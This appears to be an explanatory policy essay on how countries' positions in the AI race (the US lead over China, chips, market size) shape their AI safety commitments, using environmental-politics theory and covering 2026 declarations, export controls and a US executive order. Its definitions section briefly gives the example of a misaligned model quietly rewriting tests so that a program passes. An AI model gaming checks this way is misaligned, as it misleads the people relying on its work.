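# How a Country's Strategic Position Shapes Its AI Safety Commitments

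## AI safety commitments and the countries that make them

An AI safety commitment is a government's public promise to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Since 2023 governments have made many such commitments in summit declarations, United Nations votes, agreements with one another and their own laws. The commitments differ in what they restrict, whom they bind and which dangers they name. One explanation is that governments promise whatever suits their competitive position. On this view, a country whose companies lead in AI avoids limits on those companies, while a country that depends on foreign models asks for a say in how foreign developers build them.

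Two declarations from November 2026 show how widely countries' AI commitments differ. On 9 November, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris on the safety of the most capable models, promising outside testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Within a week, the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, France was not among the first ten signatories in San Francisco, and China signed neither.

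The Paris signatories worried mostly about what an AI system might do, while the San Francisco signatories worried mostly about who might get hold of the technology.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system, such as using it to find a way into a hospital's computer network, and it can happen even when the system is working properly.

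Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the difference can be hard to spot. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might quietly rewrite the tests. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Paris signatories named all of these, along with misuse in the cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) domains.

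The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because it changes who has to give something up. A government can reduce misuse by keeping models or chips away from people it distrusts, usually through export controls, which are limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. These cost domestic companies some sales. Export controls don't prevent misalignment, because a misaligned model is already a danger in the data centre where its developer trains it, so any restriction has to fall on the developer. Most of these developers are frontier developers, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and very few countries have one.

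### From a declaration to a law

Commitments also differ in force, and the weakest common form is the declaration. No court or agency can enforce the Paris text. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their judgement. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. Joining is therefore easy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the day of signing, and the Dutch list a day later has three more.

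Declarations about supply chains are no more binding. The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The EU joined the group's earlier declaration in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission confirmed that this text is also political and not legally binding, as Tao (2026) noted in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

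A recorded vote shows which governments refused to support a measure, whereas a government missing from a declaration may have objected to it or may never have been invited to sign. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Such resolutions are recommendations, so the 152 governments that voted in favor took on no legal duty.

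Governments use a founding agreement to set up a body and give it a task. Nine countries and the EU did this in November 2024 when they launched a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable. Its members accepted no limits on their own developers, but they gained a standing forum for meeting and running tests together, which a declaration alone would not have given them.

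The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and it allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large enough company, the fine could reach billions of euros, whereas a company that ignores the Paris declaration risks only some embarrassment.

Legal form alone is a poor basis for ranking commitments, though. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was a legal instrument, but according to Chatham House, a London think tank, it "imposed minimal binding constraints on model development". Enforcement also costs money, and Chatham House puts the EU's allocation for enforcing and implementing the AI Act at just €1 billion. A fair comparison has to cover the content of a commitment, meaning what it restricts, who bears the restriction, how binding it is, who oversees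 it and which risks it names.

Many of the best-known declarations came from one series of summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva next. The Paris declaration of November 2026 came from a separate meeting.

### How far ahead the United States is

A country's strategic position is what it has and lacks in AI relative to others: leading developers, chips, market size, dependence on foreign models, and alliances. The most disputed part is the size of the American lead over China.

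The most careful public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from some three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. American developers have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Each gap is roughly the time a Chinese model took to match an American model's score.

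Other estimates are close to this one, though some appear to differ. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the US lead at around six months. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could reach nine months because of US chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) cited a similar figure, 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, and described the two countries as near parity.

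A three percent gap and a half-year lag are more consistent than they sound. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, so a lag of seven months equaled about 9 points, or 6 percent of GPT-5's score. Even a lag of several months should therefore produce only a small percentage gap. The percentage also depends on where a scale puts its zero, which is usually arbitrary. Months are easier to interpret, and a government deciding whether it can risk a pause will probably think in months.

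Measuring the lag in months also has a flaw, because the result depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, a gap of 8 points. That works out at about 2 points a month. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of more than six months. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same.

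Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models also depend on who does the testing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was then probably China's most capable model and the best open-weight model anywhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot AI presented it as comparable to the best American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted the results on the 35 benchmarks that the company itself published and found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. An independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind both. Neither comparison could include unreleased models, and if American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true American lead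 is larger than public indexes show.

The best single estimate of the gap for late 2026 is half a year or slightly more. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing or closing, since China Daily and Ahmed described opposite trends within two months of each other.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) analyzes a possible treaty that would cap the computing power used to train a model. He assumes a seven-month American lead and warns that what each signatory wants may depend sensitively on the size of that lead. In his analysis, a larger lead leaves room for conditions that track the real level of danger more accurately but are harder to check, provided the leading country cares most about reducing risk.

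### Money, chips and markets

Figures for AI investment in the United States and China are hard to compare because they measure different things. Chatham House gives $110 billion for the United States, which counts only private investment, and $98 billion for China, which is a 2025 forecast for AI investment in general. The AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global, puts American private investment at $285.9 billion. The United States is clearly ahead, but its investment could be anywhere from slightly more than China's to about three times as much, depending on the source.

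Counts of models have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which models are important enough to include. The same edition of the AI Index lists 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. China leads on other counts, including robots and scientific publications, where it has 41 percent of top papers.

Computing power is even harder to count because companies seldom disclose how many chips they run, so spending has to serve as a proxy. Chatham House cites industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending in 2026 by hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centres. That worldwide total is not broken down by country, but the cloud providers Chatham House names (Amazon's AWS, Google and Microsoft) are all American. For comparison, the British government committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

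Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable American advantage over China, but the United States shares that advantage with others. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the circuits. Any of the three could block the whole supply chain. ASML's role gives Europe bargaining power in principle, but *Pax Silica*, a study by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, finds that the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces it.

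Market size is the only asset a government can have without a frontier AI developer. The EU has about 450 million people, and companies that want to sell to them must follow EU rules. Sometimes companies and foreign governments then adopt those rules elsewhere, which is called the Brussels effect. Chatham House judges that this has not yet happened in AI. Population is also a poor guide to leverage if a company can delay a product in Europe without losing much.

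There is no agreed measure of dependence on foreign models. Chatham House describes developing countries as reliant on American or Chinese technology, and middle powers as less willing to adopt strict rules because they are anxious about access. A middle power is a country with some influence over AI but no frontier developer comparable to the American and Chinese ones. Open-weight models can partly reduce this dependence, since a government can download one that is only some months behind the best. But running one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes many advanced chips. A country that chose Kimi K3 to avoid relying on American models would also depend on a Chinese developer for the next version.

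| | Frontier developers | Chips | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every leader on Epoch AI's index since 2023 | Designs the leading AI chips | TSMC and ASML for making them |
| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and others, about half a year behind | Short of advanced chips under US export controls | Foreign chips and chipmaking machines |
| European Union | Few; Mistral AI is the best known | ASML's machines, little chip manufacturing | Mostly US models and cloud services |
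| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned | Some design, little manufacturing | US models and investment |
| Middle powers | Smaller companies such as Cohere (Canada) and Sakana AI (Japan) | A few supply parts of the chain | US or Chinese models |

The United Kingdom and most EU members are also middle powers by the definition above. They have their own rows because the EU can legislate for a whole market at once and the United Kingdom has a government institute that tests frontier models. This testing gives the country knowledge that most countries without a leading developer lack.

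## What the interest explanation predicts and how to test it

Predicting what a country will promise requires a theory as well as knowledge of its strategic position. The most useful theory comes from environmental politics, where governments also had to decide whether to restrict their own industries because of a shared danger. The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta developed it in 1994 to explain why some countries push for strict pollution treaties and others resist them. The interest explanation, which claims that a country's strategic position predicts the content of its AI commitments, adapts their theory.

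### Pushers and draggers

In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used two variables. Ecological vulnerability is how much damage a country suffers from pollution. Abatement cost is what the country would have to spend to reduce that pollution, as a share of its GDP.

Pushers are countries that suffer a lot from pollution and can cut it cheaply, so they ask for strict rules. Draggers suffer little and would pay a lot to cut it, so they resist strict rules. Intermediates suffer a lot but would also pay a lot, while bystanders suffer little and would pay little. Both fall somewhere between pushers and draggers in the theory.

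Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, reported a mixed record for the theory. It predicted most countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer. On acid rain, it correctly predicted the pushers' positions, but most other countries did little, whichever group they belonged to. In a separate study of climate policy, Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into three expected responses, and 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among three equally likely responses would get 11 or more right about one time in seven, so this result is weak support for the theory. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recommend the theory only as a first estimate of where countries will stand.

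### Cost of restraint and risk exposure

For AI, the equivalent of abatement cost is what a country loses in wealth, security or influence by accepting a given limit. Limits on frontier models matter most here.

Chips and models give a rough measure of a country's position in AI. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15 percent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists only two notable European models from 2025, one French and one British, far fewer than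 from the United States or China.

The United States and China would therefore lose a great deal from a limit on frontier models, and the EU would lose much less. This is true for China whichever estimate of its lag is right.

The United Kingdom and the middle powers are harder to classify. They have few models to restrict, but they could lose American investment or access to American models if they annoyed Washington. The size of their economies also matters. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, a tenth of the American total, but its economy is well under a tenth the size of America's. It may therefore have more to lose than the United States relative to GDP, which is how Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured cost.

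For AI, the counterpart of ecological vulnerability is risk exposure, meaning how much harm a country expects from AI if no limit is agreed. Researchers could measure exposure to ozone loss by skin cancer rates. AI has no equivalent measure, so a proxy has to come from strategic position. The simplest is whether a government can inspect and stop the developers of the most capable models. The United States can do this, so it has less need of an international agreement. Its own models could still harm Americans, but Congress could restrict them without any other government's consent. Other countries are exposed to models their governments can't control, and this includes China as long as American models are ahead.

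| | Low risk exposure | High risk exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of restraint** | Bystanders: none of the five | Pushers: European Union, most middle powers, United Kingdom (borderline) |
| **High cost of restraint** | Draggers: United States | Intermediates: China |

Four of the five actors are in the right-hand column, which is a weakness. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warned that their categories become less robust when countries vary little, and a loss of control serious enough to cross borders would threaten everybody. So in practice, the explanation has to rely mostly on the cost of restraint.

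### Which agreement, and who decides

The grid predicts how much restraint a country wants, but not which version of an agreement it will prefer. Governments that all want a deal can still disagree about its terms.

Stephen Krasner addressed this problem in 1991, in work on global communications. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) explains that he modelled many negotiations as Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the theatre and the other dancing.

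Suppose the United States and China both want a single set of safety tests for AI models. If they adopt tests written by American institutes, the United States gets a benefit of 3 and China gets 2. If they adopt tests written at the UN, China gets 3 and the United States gets 2. Without a common set, both get 0. Once they have settled on either set, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so cheating isn't much of a worry. Their conflict is over which set to adopt, and Krasner argues that power decides this.

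According to Krasner, a powerful state can choose who negotiates, set the rules (for instance by moving first), or change the payoffs with threats and promises. A country that controls advanced chips can offer them to governments that sign and withhold them from the rest. A country with a large market can legislate early and leave foreign companies to adapt. A country that needs the agreement less also has an advantage, because its threat to walk out is believable.

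Weaker states do better in organisations where every state has one vote. Krasner's example was the International Telecommunication Union, where developing countries won some influence over radio frequencies and satellite positions. But a later study by Kai-Uwe Schrogl, which Hasenclever and his co-authors also discuss, found that reforms came only after those countries' material position had improved. If the interest explanation is right, China and the middle powers will favour UN bodies for AI, and the United States will favour groups whose members it can choose.

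Rivalry is another obstacle. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would gain more. An American government that thinks this way would limit its own developers only if China accepted a matching limit that roughly preserved the American lead.

### Promising what you would have done anyway

The Battle of the Sexes game is a poor model for a cap on training, because each side would gain by secretly breaking the cap. Treaties that give states this incentive to cheat need enforcement, and states usually avoid such treaties.

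Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, asked why states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that most treaties require very little. They compare these states to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

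In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and his co-authors took their main examples from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union's interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels, when the United States was building none. One counterexample is the later START agreement, which cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent without any enforcement provisions. Downs and his co-authors doubt that the cut was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union soon collapsed and nobody can say how many weapons it would have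 built.

They also counted the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as shallow, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. Ozone was also the case that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory explained best. The two findings are consistent, because if governments sign what already suits them, their positions will match their interests and the treaty will change little.

Depth has to be judged differently for AI laws that apply across borders. A law that falls mostly on foreign companies may change their behaviour a lot while requiring the government that passed it to give up very little. The size of a fine is therefore a poor measure of how much a government has given up.

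### How to code a commitment

Comparing dozens of declarations and laws requires a fixed set of categories. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested several, including whether a rule is hard or soft law and whether a central institution runs it. Those two help with bindingness and oversight. For all five features of a commitment's content, the categories are:

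- **What it restricts:** training and internal use of models, their release, particular uses, transfers of technology, or nothing beyond sharing information.
- **Who bears the restriction:** the government's own developers, foreign developers, users, foreign buyers, or the government itself (as with a limit on its weapons).
- **How binding it is:** a declaration, an agreement that creates a body or a duty without penalties, or a law with penalties.
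- **Who oversees it:** the company, a national or EU agency, a group of invited governments, or a body open to all states.
- **Which risks it names:** misuse, misalignment and loss of control, harm to people's rights, threats to political stability, or unequal access and dependence.

The baseline for measuring a commitment's depth is what the government and its companies were already doing on the day of signing, or what they were on course to do.

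### A prediction for each actor

The predictions below follow from the grid, from Krasner's argument about power and from the tendency of states to sign shallow agreements.

| | What it restricts | Who bears the restriction | How binding | Who oversees | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Transfers of chips, models and know-how | Foreign buyers; its own developers only by consent | Binding export controls; voluntary rules for developers | US agencies and groups it selects | Misuse, theft, use by rivals |
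| **China** | Other countries' technology controls; military uses where it is behind | Governments and developers ahead of it | Declarations abroad; binding rules at home if they don't slow its developers | UN bodies; at home, its own regulators | Unequal access and misuse; loss of control in general terms |
| **European Union** | Release of models in its market | Mostly foreign developers | Law with penalties | European Commission | A wide range, including loss of control |
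| **United Kingdom** | Little; it asks for testing before release | US developers, with their consent | Voluntary agreements | Its own institute and partner institutes | Dangers that tests can measure, such as cyber misuse and loss of control |
| **Middle powers** | Conduct of foreign developers, without loss of access | US and Chinese developers | Binding for frontier developers; light at home | Bodies where each state has a vote | Dependence, unequal access and a wide range of harms |

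The British row is based on Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's finding that countries with pollution-control technology to sell favoured stricter international rules. The United Kingdom has expertise in testing models, so the interest explanation predicts that it will promote testing, and that its ties to the United States will keep that testing voluntary. The middle-power row is the least reliable, because it treats South Korea and a country with no AI industry as one actor.

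The prediction in each row rules out some outcomes. An American law that limited how US companies train models, with no matching limit on China, would count heavily against the interest explanation. So would Chinese consent to foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories, unless China got something valuable in return. An EU law that cost European developers more than American ones would also count against it, as would strict EU rules that stayed in force after a European frontier developer emerged. Interests would also be a poor explanation for a British statute that bound American companies over Washington's objections, or for a middle power's decision to give up access to foreign models for the sake of safety.

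The interest explanation also predicts when countries will change their positions. In the ozone negotiations, countries accepted stricter rules when the cost of replacing the harmful chemicals fell. If developers find cheap ways to make models safe, draggers should become more willing to require those methods.

### What the rival explanations predict

Governments bargain with their own agencies and interest groups while they bargain abroad. In *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, Downie (2020) traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Putnam. For example, the British Department of the Environment was willing to sign a 1985 agreement on acid rain, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain's exposure to acid rain did not depend on which of them prevailed.

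In AI, domestic politics and strategic position often favour the same policy, because companies present their own interests as the nation's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that rules made by individual US states could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. If the federal government blocks those rules, it could be protecting the American lead or favouring a powerful industry, and the decision alone won't show which. A change of government is a better test, because the domestic explanation predicts that a new governing party will bring new commitments, while the interest explanation predicts that commitments will stay roughly the same as long as the country's strategic position does.

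Voters are another domestic influence. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked more than 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI regulations. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, so if governments followed their voters, American commitments would look a lot like German ones. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the Chinese and American results to the two countries' competitive positions. If they are right, strategic position partly shapes public opinion, and a match between opinion and policy wouldn't count against the interest explanation.

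**Ideas and values.** Perhaps governments mean different things by safety. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most strongly associated with safety was "health" in EU texts, "robustness" in American texts and "stability" in Chinese texts. The paper concludes that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the social order, and that rivalry alone can't explain these differences. The evidence is suggestive, but the texts include a European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, so some of the difference in vocabulary probably comes from the type of document.

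The interest explanation predicts that the risks a government names will shift with who would bear the burden of reducing them. If ideas shape its commitments instead, the government should name the same risks in every forum and keep naming them after its position changes.

Governments may act because they are frightened. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after learning how badly its own forests had suffered. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta responded to cases like this by making vulnerability in their theory depend partly on what decision makers believe. That makes the theory more realistic but much harder to refute, since any change of mind can then be counted as a change in interests. It is better to tie risk exposure to where developers build the leading models and to treat fear as a rival explanation. The fear explanation predicts that governments with very different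 positions will tighten their commitments at about the same time, after a serious incident or a jump in capability. The interest explanation predicts that even frightened governments will keep disagreeing about whose companies should be limited.

### Circular reasoning, few cases and cheap signatures

The easiest mistake is to infer a country's interests from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Someone who sees the United States oppose a limit may conclude that the country has a lot to lose from restraint, and then cite that potential loss to explain the opposition. Robert Keohane similarly criticised scholars who identified international regimes by observing behaviour and then used the regimes to explain that behaviour.

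Figures on chips and models avoid most of this circularity, because researchers can collect them without looking at safety policy. But China's share of the world's computing power is small partly because of US export controls, which are among the commitments that need explaining. Measurements of position should therefore date from before the commitment they are supposed to predict.

Having only five cases is a harder problem to solve. Strategic position has five parts (developers, chips, market size, dependence and alliances), and the rival explanations add three more possible causes, so there are eight possible causes for five cases. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta criticised an earlier comparison of British and German acid rain policy on the same grounds. It helps to combine the five parts into two variables, cost of restraint and risk exposure, and to follow each country over time. Splitting up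 the middle powers would also help, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows that researchers can treat them as 20 separate cases.

If someone writes five distinct profiles, one for each actor, all five may fit. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign five profiles to five actors, and only one is entirely right, so a random assignment would succeed with probability 1 in 120. A partial success is much less impressive, because a random assignment gets three or more right in 11 cases out of 120, or about 9 percent. If two profiles are so alike that either would fit either actor, as those of the EU and the middle powers nearly are, the chance of a perfect result doubles to 1 in 60.

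These figures assume that the author wrote the profiles without knowing the answers. Someone who reads the record first can write five profiles that are certain to fit, which makes the 1 in 120 figure meaningless. By December 2026 most of the relevant votes and laws were public, so nobody could write the predictions blind. Even if the predictions had been blind, a 1 in 120 result would only show that the match was unlikely to be luck. It wouldn't favor the interest explanation over the ideas explanation if it fit both, and the ideas explanation also predicts a distinct profile for each of the United States, China and the EU. Better evidence will come from cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes and from commitments that governments have yet to make, for example at the Geneva summit.

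The remaining difficulty is that governments can sign declarations that require nothing of them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected some draggers to sign treaties and then barely comply, because signing gives them influence over the next round of talks or a claim on other countries' money. A dragger's signature on a declaration is therefore weak evidence against the interest explanation, and a pusher's is weak evidence for it. A refusal to sign is more informative if the government was invited, because a government that turns down a promise requiring almost nothing now probably expects it to require much more later.

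Evidence should therefore count in favour of the interest explanation when a commitment imposes a real burden, the burden falls where the table predicts, and at least one rival explanation predicted something else. Evidence should count against it when a government accepts a large burden that its position gives it reason to refuse, and gets no payment or access in return. A change in commitments while strategic position stays the same also counts against it, and the timing of the change can help show which rival explanation fits better.

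## The United States: protecting a lead

A limit on building AI hurts the leading country more than its rivals, even if every country complies. Suppose the United States and China agreed never to train a model better than today's best American one. Chinese models are about 9 points behind on Epoch AI's index. If they kept gaining 15 points a year, they would reach the cap in about seven months, and the American lead would be gone.

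A limit on transfer has the opposite effect. If chip controls slowed Chinese progress to 10 points a year while American developers kept gaining 15, the gap would grow from 9 points to 14 within a year, though American chipmakers would lose some sales. The 10-point figure is hypothetical, but any slowdown would work the same way. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead should therefore put few limits on building AI and many on who can obtain it.

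### The AI Action Plan and the opportunity statement

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan treats global technological dominance as a matter of national security. It recommends removing domestic regulations that slow developers down and building data centres faster. It also recommends selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It suggests using chips that can report their location and imposing tariffs on allies that won't match American export controls. Krasner's theory predicts that a powerful state will use threats such as these tariffs to change what others gain from refusing.

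The plan gives dangerous models more attention than its title suggests. It recommends that federal agencies evaluate frontier models for national security risks and fund research on how models work internally and how to keep them under control. That research is the closest the plan comes to addressing alignment, and the federal government would pay for it instead of developers.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and offered partners American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, the administration had a text for partners to sign. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed it and that Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department,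 called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity.

The full text is in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its three priorities are regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains, and private investment. It names no risk from AI. The signatories "aim", "plan", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend" to do things, but they don't promise to do any of them. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarised the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulations. That is stronger than the wording, which never mentions strict regulation. A government with a strict AI law could sign the statement without changing that law.

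The phrase "innovation sovereignty" isn't in the statement either. Helberg used it in the speech presenting the statement, which the Indian news agency IANS covered in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He contrasted it with digital sovereignty, the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. For him, sovereignty is the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough, and trusted partners can specialise and rely on one another for the rest. This suits the United States as the leader, because a partner that specialises in chip materials and buys American models remains a customer that Washington can threaten to cut off.

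### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the most detailed account. All ten want to protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications, and sensitive technologies, including goods, software, materials and knowledge that hostile actors could use for military advantage or economic pressure. Five proposed working groups will cover innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

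The declaration is concerned with outsiders who steal, buy or disrupt something, so its definitions leave out misalignment.

The declaration obliges its signatories to do very little. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted that it creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measure depends on later decisions. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

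The shared definitions could still matter, because export controls have gaps when allies control different goods, and a common list of sensitive technologies is a first step towards matching controls. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan, the homes of ASML and TSMC, is among the ten. The declaration doesn't name China, but its language about coercion and non-market practices almost certainly refers to it. The Chinese state press took it that way, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

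### Chip controls and distillation

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a government that controls their sale can slow down a foreign developer it has no other power over. Chip controls improve safety insofar as they reduce the number of organisations that can build a model capable of serious harm. They also widen the American lead. A government pursuing either goal would usually choose the same controls, so their existence is weak evidence of its motive.

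In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. That payment doesn't make the resulting models any safer. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but that is an argument about competition, not safety. The decision is also hard to explain as protecting the US lead, because selling better chips to the closest rival probably shortens it.

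By contrast, the November 2026 rule tightened controls on chips. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. No federal safety rule delays an American model by nearly as much.

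The licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality. A Chinese developer would need a licence and an American one would not, however carefully either tested its models. The rule makes little sense as a way to prevent misalignment. It makes more sense as a way to keep a military rival from getting powerful models, and it also protects the US lead.

Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires internet access to the stronger model and far less computing power than training from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic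 forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three have reasons to slant their answers. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because the copy may acquire a model's skills without its safeguards, but the administration's stated policy emphasizes intellectual property. An executive order of June 2026, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to protecting American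 intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

### A voluntary review before release

The same executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes a government review of American models before their release, which is harder to explain by national interest. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

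For the review, federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, first build a classified test of how well a model can hack and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their own defences. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence, as the law firm Taft pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

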